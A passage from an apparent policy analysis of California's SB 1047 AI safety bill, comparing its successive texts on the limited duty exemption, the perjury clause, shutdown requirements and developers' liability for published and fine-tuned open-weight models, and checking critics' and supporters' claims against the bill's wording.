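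The enrolled text also contained one prohibition that did not mention care. A developer could not release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Read literally, this rule could be broken by a developer who took every sensible precaution but misjudged the risk. Still, it prohibited release only if the risk was unreasonable, which is much less demanding than requiring proof that there was no risk.

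The annual filing to the state also counts against the idea that developers had to certify safety. The officers who signed it had to vouch for compliance with the bill's duties. Under the 5 June text in the California Legislature's record, the filing had to describe the hazardous capabilities a model had or might have, and assess the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent harm. A bill that allowed only models proved safe would not have needed these requirements. The enrolled text kept a version of both.

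### How the limited duty exemption worked

The 5 June text, the last version of the bill to contain the exemption, gave developers two chances to avoid most of the bill's requirements, one before training a model and one after.

1. Before training, a developer could decide whether its planned model qualified, taking applicable safety guidance into account. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would be weaker than an exempt model or an uncovered, plainly harmless one.
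2. If the developer claimed the exemption, it sent the Frontier Model Division a certification explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury. It could then train the model without the full set of precautions.
3. If the claim turned out to be wrong, a developer that had made it in good faith remained in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training. It also had to stop operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.
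4. A developer that did not claim the exemption put the precautions in place, including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, and then trained the model.
5. After training, that developer tested the model. If the results showed that it qualified, the developer could certify this with its methods and results, and was then exempt. The deadline for the certification was up to 30 days after release.
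6. If the model did not qualify, the developer could still release it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The 5 June amendments accidentally undermined the first step by deleting the benchmarks its comparison relied on, which had been part of the definition of a covered model. The Frontier Model Division was due to issue guidance on the subject by July 2026, which might have fixed the problem.

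The good-faith rule in the third step was also narrower than it looks, because the 30 days ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the mistake. A developer that had claimed the exemption before training also had no duty to run the tests that might reveal a mistake. A mistake discovered later fell under a separate rule, which treated an exemption as unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing. This rule did not require developers to anticipate every misuse. The text counted a risk as foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, a federal standards body or a similar organisation had identified it by the time of release.

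### The Chamber of Commerce's catch-22

The privacy committee's analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's fullest argument against the exemption. The Chamber wrote that developers can find out what a model is able to do only by training and testing it, but that the bill would not let them train it until they had determined that it lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" that "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

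The first half of the argument is largely right. Developers cannot reliably predict what an unprecedented model will be able to do, and the comparison in the first step helped only developers whose models were less capable than an existing one. A company building the most powerful model in the world could rarely have claimed the exemption before training.

But that company could still train its model, because the bill set out what a developer had to do "before initiating training" of a model without the exemption. The exemption had been optional since 16 April, so the Chamber's argument was wrong when the committee quoted it in June. It was also wrong about the 8 April version, which required a developer to determine "whether it can make" a positive safety determination. A developer that decided it could not make one took on the other duties. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee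 had rejected the business coalition's reading at the time.

The Chamber could have raised a problem with the other route, which required the developer's protocol to identify tests and results that would be enough to show the absence of a hazardous capability, by the same standard as the exemption. The model did not have to pass those tests, but a developer might have struggled to write a compliant protocol if the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to design them. This difficulty was greatest before 5 June, when the tests had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

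Chamber of Progress made the same mistake about the option. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that anyone developing a covered model "must affirm", before testing began, that it had no hazardous capability. The group quoted wording that was in the bill only from 5 to 20 June, and even then no developer had to affirm this. On 9 August, seven weeks after the exemption was removed, CalChamber (2024) still reported that the bill required a positive safety determination before training, in a sentence almost identical to one in its April article.

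### Why the committee removed it

The privacy committee removed the exemption on 20 June for two reasons. Its staff found it confusing to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the catch-22 passage to explain why this left developers in an "impossible position". They did not mention that developers could train without the exemption. The staff also argued that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

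The second reason is coherent, but the first rests on a misreading. Removing an optional exemption made the bill stricter, because it freed no developer from any duty and imposed the full set of duties on developers whose models were plainly harmless.

Some supporters regretted the change for that reason. They expected it to raise compliance costs, particularly for developers whose models trailed the leading ones, without making anyone safer. Two weeks earlier, Thezvi had defended the exemption as the bill's protection for harmless models that happened to be large enough to be covered. He accused critics of having "willfully misrepresented" it. The critics did misdescribe the clause, but honest confusion is at least as likely an explanation, because the committee's staff, who favoured the bill, found the same argument persuasive.

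### Licences, bans and the auditor's certificate

The privacy committee's staff denied in June that the bill would create a licensing regime, in which developers need permission before they act. The staff did not name anyone who had said it would. On 7 August, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig repeated the denial in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), telling the governor and legislative leaders that companies would not need a government agency's permission before training a model.

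Those who said developers would not need government permission were right. Under the 20 June text, a developer sent its safety protocol to the Frontier Model Division, but the Division had no power to approve or reject it. The first certification of compliance was due within 30 days after the model's release, too late for a refusal to prevent it. If the Division suspected a violation, it could advise the Attorney General.

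However, the same committee added the provision that most resembled a licence. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor, a private firm accredited by the Frontier Model Division, before using or releasing a covered model. A developer that could not persuade any accredited auditor to sign could not lawfully have released its model. The staff's denial was therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that the state would have chosen who decided on individual models rather than deciding itself.

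The enrolled text no longer required developers to obtain a certificate before release. The yearly auditor had to report any failures to comply and recommend improvements, but a critical report did not by itself block a model.

The claim that the bill banned large models is harder to defend. No version set a maximum size. The compute threshold determined which models the duties applied to, and a developer that met those duties could exceed the threshold by any amount. The bill's bans depended on risk. Until 20 June, a developer without the exemption had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The privacy committee deleted that rule, and later texts prohibited only the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

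The committee made the rule on release firmer, however. Earlier texts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. Committee staff concluded from a dictionary definition that this arguably required developers only to try their best, so they replaced it with an outright prohibition. Fortune (2024) accurately reported on 15 July that developers could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". After August, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a developer that broke its duties before any harm had occurred would mostly have faced a court order rather than a fine. The state could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release, but developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

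## The claim that developers could go to prison for perjury

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required developers to make certain filings to the state "under penalty of perjury". Perjury is a felony in California, so an executive who lied in one of these filings could have gone to prison. Many critics went further and wrote that developers could go to jail for doing research, or for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model, but the bill made neither of these a crime. However, California law can treat people who swear to something without knowing whether it is true as if they had lied, which was one legal point in the critics' favor that the bill's defenders overlooked.

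### What critics claimed

An unnamed critic quoted by Brookings made the most extreme form of the claim, saying that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The Division could advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but it could not arrest, prosecute or jail anyone. No version of the bill made research an offence.

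A more common version of the claim was that developers could be jailed for wrong predictions. After the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, *Block SB 1047*, published in the newsletter From the New World, warned that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". Y Combinator made nearly the same claim in its letter opposing the bill, writing that because of the perjury clause "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024) quoted that sentence on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called it "categorically false".

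Andrew Ng, the computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a more careful argument in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He quotes wording added to the bill on 20 June, so he was writing between then and the August amendments. Ng asked how developers could work out what the bill's unclear duties required and then declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had met them. One of his examples was the duty to protect a model against misuse and unsafe modification in ways "appropriate in light of the risks", when leading researchers disagree about what would be appropriate. He correctly added that perjury could lead to fines and even jail. But his quotation makes the duty look broader than it was, because it replaces the words "controlled by the developer" after "all covered model derivatives" with an ellipsis.

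Andreessen Horowitz made the mildest claim, but the firm and Wiener quoted it differently. Wiener's letter quoted the firm as saying that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". He called this misleading, partly because it suggested that the bill covered startups. In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz quoted itself as describing liability "on startups and their founders". Wiener's version does not mention startups and is accurate, because perjury was a crime and the bill applied it to model developers. The firm's version is accurate only for a startup that trained a covered model.

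### Where the clause stood in each version

Someone who lies in a document signed under penalty of perjury faces the same criminal liability as a witness who lies under oath. Legislators twice changed which documents SB 1047 applied this to and what they had to contain, then removed the clause.

| Text in print | Filings under penalty of perjury | What they had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 15 April | A claim to the exemption before training | The developer's reasons for claiming it |
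| 16 April to 19 June | The same claim, a certification after training, and the annual certification | Also test methods and results, the model's hazardous capabilities, and the risk that the safety protocol would fail |
| 20 June and 3 July | A certification within 30 days of release, and the annual certification | Compliance with the safety duties; in the annual one, also the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail, and how the signing officer had checked |
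| Enrolled | None | An annual statement of compliance, without the perjury wording |

In the February text, only a developer that claimed the exemption before training had to certify anything under penalty of perjury. Wiener's amendments of 16 April, as published by the California Legislature, added the perjury clause to the annual certification and to the one due after training, so a developer could no longer avoid it by giving up the exemption.

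The bill came closest to punishing a wrong prediction when a developer claimed the exemption, because the developer did so before the model existed. But the certification had to specify the basis for the developer's conclusion, so the developer swore to its reasons and did not guarantee the result. On 20 June the privacy committee removed the exemption, this certification and the rule that had protected good-faith errors.

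The bill specified who had to sign only for the annual certification, which required the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The other filings were due from "the developer", which in the bill usually meant a company, and the company would have had to choose someone to sign for it, presumably an executive. A programmer who signed nothing could not have committed perjury under the bill, although Y Combinator's phrase "AI software developers" suggests programmers.

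Brookings makes a smaller error when it describes developers' safety protocols as submitted under penalty of perjury. The July text published by the California Legislature required developers to send the Frontier Model Division a copy of the protocol, but the perjury wording applied only to the certifications.

Critics could also point to the bill's official summary. Each version of the bill opened with a digest by the legislature's lawyers, and from February to July the digest included the phrase "By expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". The bill applied the existing definition of perjury to new documents, though the phrase sounds like a change to the definition itself. The digest mentioned perjury for budgetary reasons. California's constitution requires the state to reimburse local agencies for certain costs it imposes on them, and the bill provided that the state owed nothing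 here because any such costs would come from creating or changing a crime. In February and early April, the phrase came directly after the digest's description of the annual certification, which did not yet carry the perjury wording.

In his letter, Wiener wrote of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". In context he meant exposure for honest mistakes, and in the next paragraph he acknowledged that people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability. The digest still contradicts the broadest reading of his words, that the bill created no criminal exposure at all.

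### What counts as perjury in California

Section 118 of the California Penal Code defines perjury as willfully stating as true, under oath or under penalty of perjury, a material matter that one knows to be false. Under the state's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM 2640, the prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant made the statement under oath or penalty of perjury, and knew this;
- the defendant willfully stated that the information was true while knowing it was false;
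- the information was material, meaning that it would probably influence the outcome of the proceeding, whether or not it actually did;
- the defendant intended to make a false statement.

A defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Section 118 also bars a conviction if the only proof that the statement was false is one other person's testimony. Under section 126, the sentence is two, three or four years, usually served in a county jail rather than a state prison.

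Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the standard was "willfulness", not intent. Citing general definitions from the state's jury instructions, it defined willfulness as a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the facts. The instruction for perjury itself is stricter because it also requires an intention to state something false. Even by the firm's definition, an officer would have had to know the facts that made the certification untrue.

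The main problem with Y Combinator's claim is that an executive who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know that a statement omitting it is false. Only an executive who had anticipated the misuse and certified otherwise risked perjury.

However, under Section 125 of the Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement of something one knows to be false. A witness who swears that a door was locked, without knowing whether it was, cannot defend herself by saying she didn't know it was open.

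Section 125 partly supports the critics. Under it, Wiener's definition of perjury as "an intentional lie" was slightly too narrow, and Ng's argument has a legal basis that he did not mention. An officer who does not understand what a duty requires cannot know whether the company has met it. If she still certifies without qualification that it has, a prosecutor could argue that the section applies.

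But the section covers only unqualified statements, and much of the certification was assessment. An officer could have written that the company's tests had found no serious risk, described their limits, and explained how she had interpreted an unclear duty. That statement would have been true even if the tests had missed something. The protection for honest belief also remains, so an officer who had reasons to think the company was complying would be in a different position from one who had none. The format of the annual certification is uncertain, because the bill left it to the Frontier Model Division, and a form with a single box to tick would have left less room for qualifications.

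### Three officers under the June text

Suppose three companies have each released a covered model under the 20 June text, as set out in the California Legislature's privacy committee analysis. At each company, the chief technology officer signs the annual certification. It states that the company has met its duties and that testing found no serious risk of the model helping anyone build a biological weapon. A year later, it turns out that all three models can give such help.

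The first officer did not commit perjury, because she believed what she signed. She had read the test results, questioned the team and concluded that the risk was low, but the tests had missed a way of getting dangerous instructions out of the model. She would not have committed perjury even if someone had used the model to kill thousands of people. Her company might have faced a civil suit if it had broken one of its duties, but the bill provided no prison sentence for that.

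The second officer signed a statement that the company had carried out every test in its protocol, without asking whether it had. The team had skipped several. Under section 125, his unqualified statement could count as a knowing falsehood if he had no idea whether the tests had taken place. He could argue that he had assumed the team was doing its job, and a jury would have to decide whether he really believed this. His risk of conviction was real but probably small.

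From 20 June, the committee's amendments required the certification to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials he had reviewed and the testing done to support the certification. If he admitted that he had relied on his team's word, the state would know how little assurance the certification gave, and it would be hard to accuse him of deception. If he invented a review, he would be lying about his own actions, which is much easier to prove than a false belief about an AI model. The 5 June text in the California Legislature's record did not require him to describe any checks, so the case would have depended on his signature alone.

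The third officer lied by certifying that testing had found nothing after she had read a report showing that the model gave working instructions for a weapon. This is perjury, which carries a sentence of up to four years. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had used the instructions, because the crime is complete once she has submitted the false statement.

The outcomes depend on what each officer knew when signing, not on how dangerous the model turned out to be. Y Combinator's claim describes the first officer, whom jurors would not convict of perjury if they believed her account.

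### The case for the critics

The best argument against the clause concerns that last condition. A jury has to use emails, meetings and test reports to infer what someone knew. After a catastrophe, investigators could almost certainly find an engineer who had warned about something similar, and the officer would have to explain why she had disagreed. She would be innocent if she had sincerely believed the warning was mistaken, but in practice she might have to prove her sincerity to jurors who knew that a catastrophe had followed.

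Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the "inherent imprecision" of what officers had to swear to, such as the risk that a safety protocol would fail or the size of the harms a model might "reasonably" cause. There was no agreed method for estimating either. The same objection applies to the requirement that officers certify compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Experts could disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable.

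The firm overstated the risk when it wrote that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The July text required an officer's statement to cover harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", not every imaginable disaster. Leaving out a remote possibility would be perjury only if the officer knew that the omission made the statement false.

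*California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, raises the related worry that officials might decide arbitrarily which mistakes were honest and then bring criminal charges. Brookings also reports warnings about an "ambitious prosecutor" using the clause against a company. Prosecutors do have wide discretion over whom to charge, and an indictment can end a career and damage a company even if the jury acquits.

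A threat of prosecution can also do harm even if nobody is ever charged. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the filings less informative. It cited research on corporate financial disclosures, which found that disclosure beyond a certain amount was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a plausible prediction about SB 1047, since an officer could be punished for a false statement but not for listing too many risks. But the same caution could also have had benefits, since personal liability gives an officer a reason to read the test results before signing.

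The firm's argument about cost is weaker. It wrote that startups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, while large companies already had "armies" of them. But only a startup that had trained a covered model would have had to file, and legal advice on an annual certification would have cost little compared with more than $100 million of computing.

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that, to its knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". This description of the bill was out of date when the firm wrote it. The sworn filing before training had been removed on 20 June. Under the July text, the first certification was due up to 30 days after release, and the annual certification applied only while the model was in commercial or public use, or available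 for such use.

### The replies, and how rare perjury cases are

Wiener responded to the claim about misuse: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He wrote that harms caused by a model and incorrect predictions about its performance were not perjury either. He compared the certification to a driver's licence application or a tax return, which people also sign under threat of prosecution for lying. His response is correct for the first officer in the example but too reassuring for the second.

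A reply in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains a better comparison. The blogger, a practising doctor, signs medical leave forms and many other documents under penalty of perjury, and does not go to jail if a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. A diagnosis, like an assessment of an AI model, is a professional judgment made under uncertainty, so the example answers the objection that such judgments are too imprecise to swear to. It is weaker evidence of how prosecutors behave after a disaster, because a mistaken leave form does not cause thousands of deaths or attract national attention.

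Both Astral Codex Ten and Brookings add that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because it is hard to prove that someone lied deliberately. Brookings writes that convictions are rarer still, and that the penalty is usually meant mainly to emphasise the need for truthful statements. Neither gives figures. Low overall rates would also be weak evidence about SB 1047, because most statements under penalty of perjury are routine and nobody has a reason to investigate them, whereas the state would have investigated a company's certifications closely after a critical harm.

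Brookings treats whether the bill should have included a criminal penalty as a separate question from whether critics described that penalty correctly. It suggests that deliberately lying about safety might deserve criminal punishment, given the size of the harms the bill addressed. Someone could therefore think the clause unwise even while rejecting the claim about jail for honest mistakes, or support it while accepting that it carried some risk for careless officers.

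### The removal of the clause

The amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on 15 August removed the penalty of perjury. In the enrolled text published by the California Legislature, the certification became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General, which the chief technology officer or a more senior executive still had to sign. The bill's digest no longer mentioned perjury.

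Some of the bill's harshest critics acknowledged the change. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved", most notably on criminal liability, but described the earlier version as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". No version of the bill made publishing a model a crime. The perjury clause applied to false statements, whether the model was open or closed.

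According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced the perjury penalty. The July text already separately banned false or materially misleading statements about a developer's safety protocol where these violated other state law, and the Attorney General could enforce that ban through a civil suit. Lying to the state therefore remained unlawful, but the bill itself no longer exposed the signer to prison.

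Brookings doubts that the change would have made much difference, because perjury convictions are so rare. That is probably right about the number of people who would have gone to jail, but the effect on behaviour is harder to judge. A company can treat a civil penalty as a business expense, whereas an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The amendment changed nothing for the first officer in the example, who had not committed a crime under the old text either. It removed a small risk for the second officer, and it meant the third would face a civil claim instead of possible prison.

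## The claim that the bill would ban open-source releases

SB 1047 never prohibited open-weight release outright. Critics who called the bill a ban on open source conflated two arguments. The first was that developers had to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible once others have downloaded copies. The bill's wording strongly supported that argument until 5 June 2024 and gave it some support in July, but none after the August amendments. The second was that a developer would be responsible for what others did with its model. This was partly true of every version. Even the final text could have kept a company from publishing a model that became dangerous once someone removed its safeguards.

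From June onwards, both arguments concerned only models larger than any that existed, so people could have kept publishing and modifying every open model then available. From the New World overlooked this when it wrote that summer that the bill would "intentionally destroy" the open-source ecosystem. Fortune quotes Andreessen Horowitz's June letter as saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI", and Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports Y Combinator's claim that it could hamper the growth of open-source AI. These milder claims are predictions about how companies would react, and nobody can refute them from the bill's text alone.

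Some of the bill's rules made sense only if developers could publish their models. Under the 5 June text, a developer that gave others access "in a form that makes fine tuning possible" had to tell them enough to determine whether their fine-tuning had passed the limit at which the developer's responsibility ended. That limit was a share of the original training compute, so the developer would in effect have had to disclose how much compute it had used.

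### What developers had to be able to shut down

Every version of the bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the legislature rewrote the definition three times.

| Text in print | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that strangers had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April to 4 June | The model, its copies and its derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Included, if read literally |
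| 5 June | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Excluded if anyone could get the licence |
| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Disputed |
| August and enrolled | Training, and both models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

In the 8 April text, published by the California Legislature, "person" meant any individual, company or nongovernmental organisation. Read literally, the shutdown rule therefore required a developer to be able to stop a copy running on a student's laptop in another country, which no developer could do with published weights. Publishing a covered model would have breached the bill unless the developer had made a positive safety determination, which lifted the shutdown duty. CalChamber reported on 3 April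 that the shutdown rule and liability for other people's uses would impede developers' "ability to open-source their models", and its reading of the shutdown rule was fair.

A narrower reading was also possible. The bill also required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability, and the drafters may have written "a person" to cover both developers and operators, each of whom would have to stop only what ran on their own machines. The June amendment named both groups, which suggests that the drafters had intended this from the start. But no company planning a release could have relied on that reading. Brookings writes that earlier versions "unambiguously required developer control of the model", which is wrong about the April text, as is Wiener's statement that the bill had never reached released models.

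In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, Wiener asked for suggestions and noted that more than three months remained for amendments. On 5 June he added an exception for open licences. According to MultiState, the exception addressed the concern that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. It applied where the licensor had not granted the licence "on a discretionary basis" and the parties had not negotiated it separately. A typical open licence lets anyone who accepts its standard terms use the model, so the developer doesn't choose users or negotiate with them.

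The exception was clumsily worded. A developer that vetted researchers before sending them the weights would not have qualified, even though it could not have recalled those copies. The exception might also have covered a closed service sold to the public on standard terms, which its developer could have switched off in minutes.

The Chamber of Commerce told the privacy committee that the exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient", but its quotation made the clause look worse than it was. As reproduced in the committee's analysis, the quotation referred to a licence "not created by the licensor", where the bill said "granted", and left out the next words, "on a discretionary basis", without which the clause makes no sense. The rest of the passage repeated the Chamber's April complaint almost word for word, though the half about shutdown no longer applied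 to the bill.

The committee replaced the definition anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) says the change was meant to let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than in the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. It says the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

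The new wording of the shutdown requirement gave developers a weaker assurance than the exception it replaced that they would not have to shut down models outside their control. It covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so only derivatives were explicitly limited to those the developer controlled. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the requirement "only applies to models within the control of the developer". Andreessen Horowitz replied that this was "not accurate", because the requirement applied to every covered model and only derivatives had to be under a developer's control.

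The firm's reading had a reasonable legal basis. When legislators put a limit in one item of a list and leave it out of the next, courts often assume that the omission was deliberate. But the firm did not mention that the bill defined an "unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. A downloaded copy is unmodified, so it would have fallen under the third item, and the duty would have applied only if the developer controlled it. Wiener's reading fits that definition and the committee's stated purpose better. However, under his reading the second item adds little, since the developer would normally control the original anyway, and a cautious lawyer would have wanted the text corrected.

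Another flaw in the list favoured developers. A full shutdown meant stopping "any" of the three things, so a developer that could halt only its training run could have argued that it complied. The August text changed "any" to "all".

Fei-Fei Li's objection dates from the same period. According to Brookings, she argued that the kill switch would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control models after release. Brookings calls it ambiguous whether this misrepresented the bill, which is a fair assessment of how she read the clause. But even if she read it correctly, her conclusion was too broad, because the clause would have applied only to open models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. A narrower claim, that the July text might make it impossible to publish the largest future models, would have been well supported.

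Andreessen Horowitz added two weaker arguments about the switch. It claimed that all models would need one, since developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered. But a company about to use more than $100 million of computing will have a budget that lets it tell in advance. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. That would be a danger if developers had to hide a switch inside the weights, but the bill did not require this. A developer running a model on its own servers could have complied by being able to turn the servers off.

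In August the legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the second item. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a developer that has released a model's weights does not control the copies other people use and has no duty to be able to shut them down. However, the bill required operators of large clusters to be able to cut off any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including computing used to run models under the customer's control. Someone running an open model on a rented cluster of that size could have lost access to the machines, but the duty fell on the operator and did not prevent developers from releasing weights.

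### Who answered for altered copies

The argument about responsibility continued after August because the bill's rules on release covered more than what a developer controlled. Under the 20 June text, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" such harm. Neither rule contained the words "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included copies that anyone had altered. A developer therefore had to consider, before releasing a model, what other people might do with it.

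Earlier versions of the bill had placed the same burden on developers in different words, but the committee also closed a loophole. The bill had exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them. Staff pointed out that a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware, call the copy a derivative and avoid the rules. The new wording made developers responsible for both models and derivatives.

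Altered copies are a greater problem for open models because, as Brookings notes, people can remove the models' safeguards quickly and cheaply. A company that publishes the weights cannot watch for misuse, block accounts or repair a weak safeguard, and it has to assume that some users will run the model without safeguards. The bill counted removing safeguards as a "post-training modification" and required the developer's testing procedure to assess the risks of such changes. In practice, the best case for publishing would have been evidence that the model could do little harm even without its safeguards.

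Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* said the bill imposed a "requirement to prevent downstream modifications", and predicted that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California. The nearest provision was the cybersecurity duty, which from 20 June covered "unsafe" modifications of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". It never covered harmless modifications. It is unclear whether "controlled by the developer" limited only the derivatives or the covered model as well. The legislature removed a similar ambiguity from the definition of shutdown but left this one in the enrolled text. Under either reading, downloaded copies appear to fall outside the duty, because they count as derivatives and the developer does not control them. The bill put no duties on people who merely ran open models.

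The original developer's responsibility for a copy depended on how much fine-tuning the copy had received. The April text set no limit, since it excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model from the definition of a derivative. The 5 June text set a limit of 25 per cent of the original training compute. Below that limit, the original developer remained responsible, and MultiState quotes the reasoning as "you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences." Above it, the original developer was no longer responsible, but it was unclear whether anyone else was, because the text had no rule making a heavily fine-tuned copy a covered model.

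The privacy committee filled that gap on 20 June by making the copy a new covered model once it had been fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with the fine-tuner as its developer. That threshold equals 25 per cent of the training compute of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The original developer's responsibility therefore ended sooner than under the percentage rule for models above that size, and later for covered models below it.

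The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could vouch for a model's safety through that much additional training, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." Using the full allowance would have taken more computing than developers had used to train all but a handful of the models that existed then. Nobody could test in advance for everything a model might learn from so much new training.

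The staff's remedy, letting the state revise the limit from 2027, would only have shifted the difficulty to another group. A lower limit would have freed the original developer sooner, but one low enough to match the point at which fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour would have brought hobbyists under the bill. In the same analysis, the staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous", which is hard to reconcile with their doubt that developers could meet one of them. But SB 1047 required only reasonable safeguards, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would have been in a better position than the staff's doubt implied.

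### One published model under three texts

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour, and publishes the weights under a licence open to anyone. The company has trained the model to refuse questions about weapons. A stranger downloads the model, spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to remove the refusals, and uses the altered copy to help carry out a biological attack that causes mass casualties.

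Under the 8 April text, the company's safest course was to make a positive safety determination before publishing. That required ruling out a hazardous capability even after outsiders had modified the model, so the model's refusals would have been weak evidence. Without the determination, the company needed reasonable safeguards to prevent individuals from using the model or a derivative to cause critical harm, and reasonable requirements for people who built derivatives. It also needed the shutdown capability, a requirement that, read literally, made publication unlawful. The company remained responsible for the stranger's copy, and would have been even if he had spent more on it than the company had spent on the original. It could not have known in advance whose computers the shutdown had to cover, or whether a court would accept any safeguard on published weights as reasonable.

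The 20 June text contained no exemption. The company had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk, include modified copies in its testing, and withhold the weights if an unreasonable risk remained. It did not need the ability to shut down the stranger's altered copy, which was a derivative outside its control. The dispute over "a covered model" concerned the unaltered copies that he and others had downloaded. The company remained responsible for the altered copy because the stranger's fine-tuning used far less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That amount was 15 per cent of the compute used in the original training and would have cost him about $42 million. Under the 5 June text, the limit for this model had been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $69 million.

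The California Legislature's enrolled text resolved the shutdown question in the developer's favour. It also prohibited release only where there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" critical harm, where the June text had said "can cause or enable". It no longer counted harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explains that the developer of a model that was later altered would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but might be if the original model had given the attacker real help.

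Whether the company had acted lawfully would then have depended largely on what it knew when it published. If it had tested the model with the refusals removed and found that it added little to what an attacker could do anyway, the company would have had a good defence, even though the tests turned out to be wrong. If the tests had shown that the modified model gave serious help with biological weapons, publishing the weights would have been very hard to defend, so the bill would in effect have banned the open release of models like it. The company could still have offered the model through its own servers if its safeguards there reduced the risk enough.

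There was no agreed point between those two results at which the risk became unreasonable. Courts would have judged reasonable care partly by comparing a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers. If most peers kept their models closed, a court might have found an open developer's protocol inferior simply because it could not include monitoring or withdrawing the model. But the developer could have answered that its model was less dangerous or that openness had benefits.

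The company could not have used its licence to shift liability for violating the bill to the people who downloaded the model. The enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted that liability to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products.

A drafting error made the stranger's copy harder to classify. When the legislature added the $10 million floor for fine-tuners, it put the same wording into the definition of a derivative, so a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated the stranger's cheaply altered copy as neither a covered model nor a derivative. The sponsors' summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which was surely the intended meaning. The error probably would not have protected the company, since its original model could still have materially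 enabled the attack.

The bill was also unclear about copies that several people modify in turn, as happens with open models. If ten people had each fine-tuned the same copy in turn, each using a fifth of the threshold amount, none of them would have counted as a developer. The copy would have received twice the threshold in total, and the definitions did not settle whether the original company was still responsible for it.

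### Objections from open-source developers

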